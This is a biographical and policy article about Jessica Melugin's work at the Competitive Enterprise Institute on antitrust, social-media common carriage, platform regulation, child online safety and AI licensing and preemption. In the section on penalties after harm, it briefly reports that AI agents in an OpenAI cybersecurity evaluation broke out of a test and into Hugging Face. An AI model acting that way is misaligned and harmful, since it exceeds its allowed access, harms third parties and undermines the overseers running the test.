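# Jessica Melugin: career and technology policy work at the Competitive Enterprise Institute

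## Her career and the institute she worked for

Jessica Melugin is an American policy analyst who writes about technology regulation from a free-market position. Until 2026 she directed the Center for Technology and Innovation at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a non-profit think tank in Washington that argues for limited government and less regulation. She worked on antitrust, online speech, privacy, telecommunications and, in later years, artificial intelligence. While Congress debated bills on the largest online platforms and on children's use of social media, journalists, conference organisers and committee staff often turned to her for the case against new rules. She testified before a House subcommittee on AI and competition in April 2025. POPVOX, a website that follows Congress, lists two appearances by her before the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee.

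Antitrust is the law against monopolisation and against mergers or agreements that harm competition. People who accept that law still disagree about what counts as harm. Free-market analysts generally defend the consumer welfare standard, the view that antitrust should apply only to measurable harm to consumers, such as higher prices, lower quality or less innovation. Under this standard, a company may grow very large and even drive out its rivals, as long as its customers are no worse off.

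The same analysts tend to oppose ex ante regulation, which sets rules for firms in advance instead of penalizing them after harm has occurred. For example, an online shop might rank its own goods above those of other sellers. Under the consumer welfare standard, a government that sued the shop would have to show that the ranking harmed shoppers. An ex ante rule could forbid the practice for every shop above a certain size before anyone had shown harm.

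### CEI and its technology center

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) is a think tank, an organisation funded by donations that employs researchers to study public policy and persuade others of their conclusions. Fred L. Smith Jr. founded it in 1984 and ran it until 2013; its president is now Kent Lassman. CEI describes its mission as reforming the country's regulatory system and promoting economic liberty, and it works on energy, finance, labour, transport, food and drugs as well as technology. It takes a side openly, promising "the uncompromising case for economic freedom" on its staff page.

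Staff at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) issue press statements on the day of a vote, follow them with blog posts and newspaper articles, and spend months on longer studies. They also file regulatory comments, which are written responses to an agency's request for public views on a proposal. CEI lists work of all these kinds by Melugin, including comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on personalised pricing and a filing supporting the cable companies Charter and Cox, which were asking regulators to approve a change in Cox's ownership.

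The House passed the KIDS Act, a package of online child-safety rules, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *E&C Leaders Celebrate House Passage of KIDS Act* (2026). CEI published Melugin's objection the same day. She argued that the bill would restrict access to lawful speech and replace parents' judgment with regulators'.

The effect of this kind of work is hard to measure from outside. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Achievement Report* (2020) states that major media cited the institute's work thousands of times a year and that members of Congress and executive officials used it as a basis for reform proposals. This is the institute's own account of its success, and a citation count does not show that the work changed any votes.

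Melugin worked in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's Center for Technology and Innovation, which had a narrower brief than the institute as a whole. The institute states that the Center exists to "keep the regulatory state from encroaching upon frontier industries" and to stop old regulations from holding back new technologies. The Center's staff presume that innovation tends to make the world safer, healthier and happier, and that government intervention tends to do the opposite. This presumption puts the burden on regulators to prove that a rule is needed, rather than on companies to prove that their products are safe. The Center does want some law, and aims to extend property rights and contract, which it regards as the institutions that free markets need to function.

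The Center was small. Its page listed six people in early November 2026, two of whom were CEI's president and its founder. Besides Melugin, only research fellow Alex Reinauer and adjunct fellow Brian Rankin were listed as covering technology and telecommunications. The Center also covers medicine, and most of its recent blog posts that autumn were about drug approvals, drug prices and Medicare.

### Education and posts

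Most of what is public about her career comes from author and speaker profiles, nearly all undated and most titled *Jessica Melugin*. They agree that she graduated magna cum laude from Claremont McKenna College, a liberal arts college in California, with a degree in government and art history. Her honors thesis traced the development of American antitrust law relevant to the Microsoft trial, in which the US government accused the company of illegally protecting its Windows operating system's monopoly. That trial opened in October 1998, which suggests that she finished her degree in the late 1990s or later. The case was an early test of whether an 1890 law could deal with a software market, and in much of her later work she asks the same question about online platforms.

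Before CEI she worked at two other free-market think tanks, the Manhattan Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, according to a biography that the conference organiser Informa Connect published for an antitrust conference in San Francisco in May 2025. The biography gives no job titles or dates for either position.

The earliest dated item in her public record is an opinion piece, "Internet sales tax bill a bad idea", which the Washington Examiner ran on 9 March 2013. Online sales tax was one of her main subjects in those years. An early profile from the Foundation for Economic Education, a libertarian educational group, gives her title as associate director of the Center and her topics as electronic commerce, internet taxation, antitrust and net neutrality (rules that would make internet providers treat all traffic alike).

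She probably became director no later than 2022. A profile from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that works on competition policy, gives her that title, calls her a 2022 fellow of the Innovators Network Foundation, and does not mention 2023. No reliable source gives the year she joined CEI or the year she was promoted.

The fellowship was in antitrust and competition policy. Her profile at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, another research group, and a second Informa Connect biography both list it for 2022 and 2023. It may have lasted longer, since the Civitas Institute, part of the University of Texas at Austin, still describes her as a fellow, without giving a year, on a page that includes two articles she wrote in 2025.

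The end of her directorship is easier to date, but only approximately. CEI's staff list named her as director in June 2026, and the Center's page still did so on 2 November. By 25 November, CEI had changed her biography to say she "was the director". Staff pages often lag behind events, so she may have left well before the wording changed. CEI's biography gives no leaving date, next position or successor.

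### Work in the press

Opinion articles make up the largest part of her media record. CEI's biography lists The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, USA Today, Bloomberg Law and National Review, among others, and the older profiles also list regional papers such as The Sacramento Bee and The San Jose Mercury News. Her headlines tend to state her position. When a House committee summoned Amazon's founder in July 2020, she wrote "Congress is dragging Jeff Bezos to the Hill to explain a routine business strategy" for the Washington Examiner. For the Civitas Institute, she wrote "What Is MAGA Antitrust?" in April 2025 and "Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America's AI Edge" that July.

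Between late January and mid-March 2022, the Examiner ran six of her pieces under its business and crime headings, where readers expect news. One covered a Senate committee's vote for a bill aimed at Apple's and Google's app stores, and another covered the position of social media firms in the Russia-Ukraine war. Her archive at the paper runs to nine pages, and the last page, which holds her ten oldest pieces, already reaches March 2022, so she wrote most of her Examiner articles after that date.

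Reporters also quoted her, usually as a critic of a new rule or lawsuit. The Competitive Enterprise Institute lists quotations in The Wall Street Journal, the Daily Wire and the Washington Examiner. In the Journal, she commented on a trial over claims that social media harms teenagers, and said that plaintiffs' lawyers had been trying to get around Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The Daily Wire quoted her after Australia barred children under 16 from having accounts on many social media platforms, and the Examiner quoted her on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a US bill that would place duties on online services used by minors.

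Her broadcast appearances are well documented, but few of them are dated. The International Center for Law & Economics lists television appearances on C-SPAN's *Washington Journal*, CNBC's *Power Lunch* and Fox Business's *Varney & Co.*, and radio appearances on NPR's *Marketplace* and SiriusXM's *The David Webb Show*. These programs have quite different audiences, since C-SPAN and NPR are not conservative outlets. She has also appeared on the podcast *How the World Works*, whose host, Kevin D. Williamson, is CEI's writer in residence.

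She also spoke on expert panels. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank for technology policy, lists three from 2025. The panels on 26 June and 16 December covered the FTC's antitrust case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The panel on 4 December covered foreign measures that ITIF regards as attacks on American technology firms.

### Donors and independence

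Melugin argued against rules that would have cost large technology companies money, so it matters whether those companies paid her employer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute says that individuals, businesses and foundations fund its work, that it takes no government money, and that its policy experts direct the work independently. It does not publish how much each donor gives.

Grantmakers' tax filings show some of CEI's funding. *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, a profile by the grant-data company Grantable, uses these filings to count $24.2 million from 75 funders between 2021 and 2024. Donors Trust gave the most, $7.6 million, followed by the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program with $5.5 million. Both distribute money from accounts they manage for other donors, so the filings do not identify the original donors. The Sarah Scaife Foundation and the Searle Freedom Trust gave $1.9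 million each, and Richard Tren, a Searle program officer, sits on CEI's board.

In July 2019 The New York Times' *Following the Money That Undermines Climate Science* described the printed programme of a CEI gala, which listed Google and Amazon among the sponsors. CEI confirmed that the programme was genuine. CEI is also in Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, the company's 2025 list of the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy staff, which gives no amounts. Meta names CEI among the outside groups it worked with in 2025, and adds that it sometimes supports such groups' events and that listing a group is not an endorsement. Unlike Google's list, Meta's does not establish that the company gave CEI any money.

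Tech Transparency Project's *Google and the Koch Network* counts CEI among at least 32 policy groups and universities that have taken money from both Google and the conservative Koch family's network since 2010. It describes Google's allies as "all working to protect Google and its profits from regulation". Perez and Zelina (2019) treat donations to think tanks as a less visible complement to lobbying, on which Amazon, Facebook and Google had already spent $33 million in Washington that year.

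Stephanie Kirchgaessner (2019) of the Guardian asked Google and CEI about the funding. In her article, which Mother Jones ran in the United States as *Google Has Made Some Generous Contributions to Climate Change Deniers* (2019), people close to Google said that it gave to such groups to influence conservative lawmakers and, above all, to help pay for the groups' deregulatory agenda. Google's spokesperson said that the company sponsored organisations across the political spectrum and did not endorse everything they stood for. CEI replied that it "respects the privacy of its donors" and would not answer questions about Google. The article was mainly about climate policy and does not mention Melugin. The CEI figure it focused on was Myron Ebell, then the institute's director of energy and environment policy.

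The ties are real, but they do not show that Google bought CEI's opinions. CEI was arguing for free markets 14 years before Google existed, and Google's list also includes the progressive Center for American Progress. In 2018 a lawyer then at CEI went to the Supreme Court to oppose a class-action settlement that Google had agreed to. One of Kirchgaessner's sources, who knew how Google made these decisions, said that on technology regulation the company "has to find friends wherever they can", which sounds more like looking for allies than buying views. Funding can still determine how many analysts an ally employs and which subjects they have time for. Without knowing the amounts, nobody outside CEI can tell how much it did so at Melugin's Center.

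## Her work on antitrust and online speech

The merits of Melugin's arguments do not depend on who paid for them. She made many of them in two long studies for CEI and in shorter pieces on bills before Congress. They concern four proposals: limits on buying start-ups, a requirement that social media companies carry every speaker, rules set in advance for the largest platforms, and online child-safety law.

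### Buying start-ups

Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have each bought hundreds of companies, and until recently US antitrust agencies had challenged none of those purchases, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Antitrust Enforcement in the Crosshairs*. In a "killer acquisition", a market leader buys a would-be competitor to shut down its product. If this happens often, investors may stop funding start-ups near the leader's business, creating a "kill zone". In 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to ban mergers worth more than $5 billion and smaller ones that would give a company more than 33% of its market. The FTC, then under Lina Khan, was rewriting its merger rules to deter such deals.

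In *M&As Are A-Okay* (2023), Melugin replied that killer acquisitions rarely make business sense. Few firms can afford to buy every possible rival, and a firm that has paid for a product usually has good reason to offer it to customers. She conceded that some buyers do shut down the products they acquire, but didn't think this justified obstructing other acquisitions. Her main example was Facebook, now Meta, which bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, when the app made no profit and had 13 employees and 30 million users. Instagram later passed 2 billion users. Facebook also bought WhatsApp in 2014 and dropped the app's fees.

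She then turned to start-up funding. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and profit only when they can sell those shares, either on the stock market or to a larger company. Stock market listings are rare, so investors will back fewer start-ups if the law stops larger companies from buying them. Melugin cited a 2019 survey in which half of start-ups called a sale their most realistic long-term goal. If governments want fewer sales, she argued, they should make listing cheaper by repealing financial rules such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounts.

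The research she cited on this point is fairly good. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer examined 32,367 venture capital deals and 392 purchases of start-ups by the five large firms, and found that investment in a line of business rose after one of the five bought a start-up in it. A paper on kill zones found the opposite, but it covered only nine purchases, as The National Interest's *A New Report Says That Tech Mergers Are Stifling Innovation* points out.

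Her evidence on killer acquisitions is weaker. She relied on Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch, who found only one among 175 purchases. By her own account, they counted a purchase only if the start-up already had a substantial user base. That leaves out young companies bought before they grew, the ones critics worry about most. Gautier and Lamesch also found that the buyers shut down most of the products they acquired. Melugin took this to mean the buyers wanted the staff and technology for their own products. She may be right, but customers still lost the original products.

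Supporters of stricter review cite the drug industry, where Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found that a significant share of mergers were killer acquisitions, according to *Antitrust Policy and Legal Standards for Build-or-Buy Decisions*. Their better reply is that a purchase can harm competition even if the product survives. The FTC sued Meta on this theory, alleging that the company bought Instagram and WhatsApp to stop them from becoming rivals, The Denver Gazette reported. Instagram's later growth does not disprove that claim, because an independent Instagram might also have grown and competed with Facebook for users and advertisers.

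Melugin answered that Facebook faced plenty of rivals anyway. When the trial opened in April 2025, she wrote in a Washington Examiner article, *FTC’s antitrust crusade against Meta contradicts key parts of the Trump agenda*, that YouTube had grown from 88 million users to 2.53 billion since 2012, and that TikTok had entered the market and succeeded. She suggested that merger challenges should carry a "best if used by" date. The FTC lost, according to the newsletter *Monopoly Round-Up*.

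Her opponents in that case were Republicans, since the first Trump administration had filed the suit and the second took it to trial. Some officials in the second administration were also making a conservative case for strict enforcement. Meador (2025), an FTC commissioner, wrote in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative* that conservatives had been wilfully blind to the dangers of economic power. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, traced strict enforcement to conservative first principles in her speech *The Conservative Roots of America First Antitrust Enforcement*. Melugin's Civitas Institute essay "What Is MAGA Antitrust?" is part of this dispute among conservatives. In the Examiner she had argued that breaking up Meta would undercut the administration's hopes for American AI. She added that conservatives with grievances about online speech now had two friendly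 platforms, X and Truth Social.

Federal policy has since moved towards her position. By August 2026 enforcers regarded most mergers as benign and had settled major cases against the ticketing company Live Nation and the rental software firm RealPage, according to The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust as Anti-Oligarch Policy* (2026), which criticizes the change.

### Social media as a common carrier

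Conservatives who believed that social media companies were suppressing their views also wanted the companies regulated as common carriers, which, like railways and telephone companies, must serve all customers on the same terms. In April 2021, Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there was "a fair argument" for viewing some platforms as common carriers (Rinehart and Crosby, 2022, *Is Common Carriage a Good Framework for Social Media Platforms?*). Florida barred platforms from cutting off political candidates' posts, and Texas barred them from removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed.

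In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Don't Confuse the Platform with the Train*, Melugin opposed regulating social media companies as common carriers. She wrote it with Dan Greenberg, according to the institute's press release, *Regulating Social Media Companies as Common Carriers Would Undermine User Experience Online*.

The Communications Act of 1934 gives a circular definition of a common carrier, as anyone "engaged as a common carrier for hire", so Greenberg and Melugin looked at what carriers do and which businesses the law excludes. A carrier offers its service to the public at large, charges for it, and passes messages on unchanged. Congress exempted radio stations, and later law also excluded news agencies, most cable television and computer services that process information. Greenberg and Melugin inferred from these exceptions that a business that creates or alters what it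 carries is not a common carrier. By that rule, social media companies do not qualify, because they select, rank and remove posts, and that selection is much of what they offer.

Greenberg and Melugin also argued that social media platforms lack the monopoly that usually justifies common carriage. A town may have only one railway, but the average social media user has 6.6 accounts and can open another for free. They added that even a railway may eject a passenger who starts a fight. A platform that had to keep nearly all lawful posts would fill with spam, pornography and abuse, and lose its users and advertisers.

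Supporters of common carriage have a good reply, which starts from the origins of Section 230. In the 1990s courts were deciding whether such services should answer for defamation by their users. CompuServe, which did not moderate its forums, won its case in 1991. Prodigy, which did, lost in 1995. Companies thus had a reason to leave everything up, and Congress removed it in 1996 by protecting them whether they moderated or not. Greenberg and Melugin compared the result with older businesses:

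| Business | Chooses what it carries | Liable for others' defamation |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Yes | Yes |
| Bookshop | Yes | Only if it knew or should have known |
| Telephone company | No | No |
| Social media company | Yes | No |

On this comparison, social media companies can choose what they carry, as a bookshop can, while having a telephone company's immunity from liability for it. Governments have traditionally given carriers relief from liability in return for a duty not to discriminate, according to *Bargaining for Free Speech* (2020), and supporters of common carrier rules want social media companies to accept the same bargain. Greenberg and Melugin answered that the immunity has been worthwhile because it has let far more people speak. Brookings' *Social media companies and common carrier status* adds the legal objection that Section 230 encourages companies to remove offensive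 material, which a common carrier may not do.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh offered a narrower version in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* (2021). A law might require platforms to host an account and deliver its posts to its followers, but let them choose what to recommend to everyone else. Greenberg and Melugin conceded that this might be constitutional, but called such limited rules "a foot in the door". This objection is weaker than their others. Volokh's rule would require platforms to deliver posts only to people who had chosen to follow the account, so the prediction of feeds full of spam would mostly not apply.

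They also predicted that the Florida and Texas laws would fail in court. The Supreme Court considered both in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) but did not strike either down. It ruled instead on what challengers must show to defeat a whole law at once, as *First Amendment Governance* explains. The Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to display can be protected speech, which supports Greenberg and Melugin's position. Yoo (2024) also supports it, finding in *What's in a Name?* that social media companies do not meet the criteria of monopoly power or compensating benefits.

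Opponents of common carriage can still object to the present arrangement. In *Platform Federalism*, Monteiro (2026) agrees that neutrality rules would harm users but argues that platforms have too much power and that Congress meant users to have control. Greenberg and Melugin expected the market to give users that control through networks such as Mastodon, where users do the moderating.

### AICOA and the Digital Markets Act

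Melugin objected that advance rules forbid conduct that often benefits customers. The main American proposal for such rules is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA). Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, revived it in June 2026 after earlier versions failed amid strong opposition from the technology industry, as Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reported.

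The new version would cover only platforms that average at least $175 billion in yearly revenue and reach at least 34% of American households or users over 12, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*. Those platforms could not unfairly favour their own products, use sellers' private data to copy them, lock users into default settings, or make access depend on buying an unrelated service. Federal agencies and state attorneys general would enforce the rules in court.

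The European Union already has such a law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It applies to companies that the European Commission names as gatekeepers. These generally have at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU revenue or a market value of €75 billion, and also run a service with 45 million monthly users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals', must allow other app stores on its devices, and needs a person's consent to combine their data from separate services. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

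In the Competitive Enterprise Institute statement *AICOA's heavy-handed approach would harm consumers, stifle innovation, and degrade security*, Melugin argued that AICOA would leave users with worse services and weaker privacy and security. She called the American platform model one of history's most successful business innovations and said that the DMA had produced nearly the opposite in Europe. In the same statement, her colleague Alex Reinauer made the legal argument that AICOA would replace close economic analysis of each case with arbitrary thresholds and presumptions of harm. Melugin repeated her warning in a blog post, "The EU ran the experiment, America should not repeat it". When the Commission moved to name Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers on a preliminary basis, she responded with "DMA has its head in the Clouds", also published by the institute. Cloud services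 rent computing power mostly to other businesses, so the decision would extend the law well beyond app stores and search engines.

The bill's sponsors have answers to most of these criticisms. Platforms could defend any conduct needed to prevent fraud or protect privacy and security, and enforcers could act only against conduct that harms competition. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a digital rights group, endorsed the bill and noted that the sponsors had revised it significantly. Endorsements from Yelp and DuckDuckGo carry less weight because both companies compete with Google and would gain from the rules.

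Melugin's comparison with Europe is also weaker than she made it sound. Europe had few large technology companies long before most of the DMA's duties took effect in March 2024, so the law may make the shortage worse but cannot have caused it.

### Children and online speech

Melugin argued against child-safety bills largely on grounds of free speech and parental authority. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) now has two versions. The Senate version would give platforms a duty of care to reduce harms to minors such as depression, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. House negotiators feared that this would push companies to censor lawful speech and replaced it with specific design rules, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*. The House version is part of the KIDS Act, which the House passed in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, platforms would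 need reasonable policies against harms such as threats of violence and sexual exploitation, and another part of the Act covers age verification for sexual material.

Melugin still objected, citing the bill's incentives for age verification and its "onerous directives for product design". Earlier, when a House committee was reportedly considering a plan to combine KOSA with limits on state AI laws, she argued in *Preempting state-level AI regulation shouldn’t come at the expense of speech rights* that KOSA threatened lawful speech, online privacy and parents' control over their children's safety. She put the last point more bluntly in the titles of two articles, "KOSA is a poor substitute for parenting" in the Washington Times and "Won't Anyone Think of the Parents?" in National Review in 2026.

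Civil liberties groups share much of this worry. A site that must treat minors differently has to identify them, which can mean checking adults as well. A company that regulators can sue over its moderation will tend to delete too much. EFF's *House Passed KIDS Act Senate Should Reject It* (2026) gives the example of a teenager looking for advice about a parent's gambling. The ACLU's *Oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act)* (2026) also warns of censorship and privacy risks. The two sides disagree about the remedy, because EFF wants a strong federal privacy law that would ban advertising based on tracking people across the web.

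Child-safety groups reply that parents cannot do this job alone. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, wants Congress to shift more of the burden from parents to companies. A parent can take away a phone but cannot redesign a feed or stop strangers from messaging other people's children, and a child kept off an app may lose touch with friends who use it. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *House Should Reject KIDS Act That Benefits Big Tech, Not Kids* (2026) opposed the House bill as too weak and too restrictive of state laws, and 44 attorneys general also opposed it. The version the House passed would preserve state laws that give minors greater protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act*. In August, a Senate committee approved the version with the duty of care, but the two chambers would still have to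 settle their differences, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

Some families sued instead. In "Chasing Platforms Instead of Ambulances", also for National Review in 2026, Melugin wrote that a trial opening in California could "redefine the boundaries of free expression on the internet". Plaintiffs in these cases blame the product's design, such as endless feeds, rather than users' posts. Melugin saw this as a way around Section 230. She had a point, since an endless feed does little harm without posts that people want to keep reading. But the company designs the feed, and Section 230 was written to protect companies from responsibility for other people's words.

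### Premises common to the four cases

In all four cases Melugin assumed that people can protect themselves through their own choices. Founders can refuse to sell, users can open another account, shoppers can go elsewhere, and parents can say no. She also doubted that officials could predict which mergers or product designs would turn out badly, especially in a fast-moving industry. She treated a platform as its owner's property, to run and edit as the owner sees fit. Greenberg and Melugin argued in the common carriage study that "the biggest costs of regulation are the market solutions it prevents".

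The assumption about choice matters most, and it holds better for some people than for others. An adult who dislikes one social network can easily join another, but a small seller that gets most of its orders through Amazon has much less freedom to leave, as does a 13-year-old whose friends all use the same app.

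## Her case against AI licensing and state AI laws

Melugin came to AI through antitrust. Her early profile at the Foundation for Economic Education does not list AI among her subjects. A later Informa Connect biography does, and it lists her for a conference session called "AI Through the Eyes of Antitrust". The biography is undated but mentions her 2023 fellowship, so it is no older than that. Melugin already doubted that officials can predict how a fast-moving industry will turn out, and she applied that doubt to AI.

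### The licensing proposal

Her main statement on AI licensing, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Expert Warns One-Size-Fits-All Regulation of Artificial Intelligence will Hamper Innovation*, responded to a hearing that day at which the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned technology executives about AI. The statement is undated but probably concerns the hearing of 16 May 2023, whose official record is the committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). The witnesses at that hearing were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor.

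Under AI licensing, a developer needs government permission to build or release certain systems. Altman asked for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed him a few days later. Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Montgomery wanted something narrower, which she called "precision regulation", Fortune (2023) reported.

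Melugin objected that officials could not foresee AI's problems, that companies would respond to them "better and faster than regulation", and that established firms would use the rules to keep out competitors. She accepted that there would be problems, including with privacy and intellectual property. Her statement is three paragraphs long and cites no evidence.

Melugin and the senators agreed that regulation lags behind technology. Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by recalling the harm done when "technology outpaces regulation" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He concluded that Congress should act sooner, while Melugin concluded that it should not try. Hodan Omaar argued more precisely in the Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision-Making* (2023) that regulators need to know the industry they oversee, and that no single agency could know every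 industry. Daniel Castro made the same point about health care and transport in ITIF's *Sudden Push to Require Licenses for Advanced AI Sparks Major Debate* (2023). Their argument is easier to defend than Melugin's because it leaves room for rules written by people who know the field.

Licensing also requires less foresight than Melugin suggested. An agency could test new models for a few known dangers, such as helping users make weapons or break into computers, without predicting everything else AI might do.

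### Compliance costs and rent-seeking

Melugin's warning about established firms is about rent-seeking, which means gaining money or advantage by shaping government rules instead of serving customers better. The argument works because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a licence costs every developer $2 million a year in testing, lawyers and paperwork.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
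|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Profit before the licence | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Cost of the licence | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.02% | 20% |
| Result after the licence | $998 million profit | $1 million loss |

The large firm can easily absorb the cost, but the small one has to close or sell. If ten such small firms close and the large firm picks up half their business, it gains $50 million in revenue. At the same 10% profit margin, that adds $5 million a year in profit, more than twice the cost of the licence. The large firm would then have good reason to ask for regulation. A Washington Examiner opinion piece on the hearing described the same pattern in banking.

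The example assumes that both firms need a licence. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reports that Altman proposed licences only above a certain scale and said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. With that exemption, the small firm would pay nothing, so licensing would not close it and benefit the large firm. Melugin's argument would still apply to a company just big enough to need a licence, which may be the leaders' most serious challenger. A fixed threshold would also cover more firms as computing gets cheaper.

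An established firm's motives for supporting a rule don't determine whether the rule is good. OpenAI might have wanted licensing for selfish reasons and still have been right that some models need checking before release.

### Penalties after the harm

The best argument for licensing is that penalties can come too late. Fines and lawsuits work well when the harm is limited and the company can pay for it. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, no court could undo the harm, and the developer might owe far more than it owned. Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, it has too little reason to guard against disasters that would cost more than that. Governments require approval for new drugs and nuclear plants partly for this reason.

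Melugin claims that companies correct problems faster than regulators do. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by the independent evaluator METR. California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The incident counts against Melugin's claim because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent the break-in and did not.

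The incident is weaker evidence for licensing. The agents broke out during a test, so a licence that OpenAI needed only before release would not have stopped them, though rules on how companies build and test models might have. Melugin's approach also relies on remedies such as lawsuits after the event, which may be adequate for a break-in but would not be for an epidemic.

Melugin weighed these risks against what people would lose if AI were delayed. In a May 2026 Miami Herald commentary, *How AI is already improving lives*, she and CEI economist Jeremy Nighohossian argued that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, speeds up drug development, and that a Mayo Clinic system can detect cancer up to three years earlier than current systems. They added that there are more radiologists than ten years ago, although experts had predicted that AI would replace them.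 They also argued that very small businesses could use AI agents for work they cannot afford to hire people to do, such as building a website.

These benefits are a good reason not to regulate AI as a whole. They are a weaker argument against licensing the most capable general-purpose models, since such a rule need not cover a specialised tool for reading scans. Melugin and Nighohossian also wrote that leading models were doubling their capabilities every four months. At that speed regulators will struggle to keep up, but so will companies and courts that wait for harm to appear.

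The Trump administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful AI models before choosing a lighter approach, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order that set up a voluntary federal review of such models, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Melugin's colleague Wayne Crews wrote most of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's response, *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, including the warnings about "trusted partners" and government steering of the industry.

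Only the last two sentences are Melugin's. She approved of the decision to stop short of mandatory licensing but saw "plenty of room for future regulatory overreach". She also said Congress needed to deliberate very carefully on balancing safety with innovation and competitiveness. In her statement on the Senate hearing, she had said the members had "absolutely no idea" how the technology worked. Two sentences are limited evidence, but by 2026 she was at least treating safety as a question for Congress to weigh.

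### The case for preemption

Melugin had also wanted Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws for at least a year. In 2025, a House committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. "The joy of federal preemption may soon be upon us," she wrote in *A light in the darkness*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute blog post. She argued that preemption was probably the best thing Congress could do for AI, a point she also made in her testimony that April.

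Melugin argued that complying with all of the about 1,000 AI bills pending or enacted in the states would hold American companies back in competition with China. She said state lawmakers probably did not have the expertise to predict where AI was going "(if anyone does)", so it was better to let innovation proceed and then deal with "whatever problems actually materialize". She also argued that AI was plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's authority.

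The figure of 1,000 overstates the burden because it includes bills that may never pass. The law firm Ropes & Gray counts 38 states that adopted AI legislation in 2025, which is still a lot for a start-up to follow. The constitutional argument is weaker than Melugin suggested, because although Congress can regulate interstate commerce, states usually can too until Congress overrides them. Ropes & Gray notes that the Supreme Court does not strike down a state law merely because it has effects beyond the state's borders.

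The moratorium's supporters cut it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to broadband funding, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it.

Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Melugin called "a mixed bag" in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI experts react to White House AI Action Plan*. She liked its criticism of state regulation and its proposal to review FTC actions that might discourage AI investment. She doubted that officials could separate "woke" bias from minority opinion, and thought the administration had too much faith in what it could predict and fund efficiently. In a radio interview, she said the plan's main gap was the lack of federal preemption. She made the same rent-seeking argument against state laws as she had against a federal licence, saying "Only the big guys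 can afford to comply with 50 different rulebooks," according to *White House AI Strategy Garners Praise and Caution From Tech Policy Expert* from Chicago's Morning Answer.

CEI repeated the case for preemption in October 2025, in comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Melugin and Alex Reinauer signed the comments, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) stated that they represented the institute's views and not those of any employee. The passage on preemption is clearly based on her blog post, repeating several sentences almost word for word but with "regulatory hellscape" changed to "regulatory landscape". A footnote confirms that a quoted passage on merger rules is also hers. It is unclear which of them wrote the rest, which is mainly about antitrust. It includes a useful suggestion that the antitrust agencies clarify when competing AI companies may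 work together on safety.

### What the president could not do alone

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness*, Melugin supported the order and said "Congress should codify this approach".

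The title of that statement is misleading, because an executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. Ropes & Gray explains that preemption has to come from a statute or from a regulation that Congress has authorised, and that companies must obey a state law until a court blocks it. Melugin seems to have understood this. According to *Trump AI Order Sparks Debate Over Innovation, Federal Authority, and Parental Rights*, a summary of another radio interview by Chicago's Morning Answer, she said that durable preemption would probably need an act of Congress, which would also give companies legal clarity and stability.

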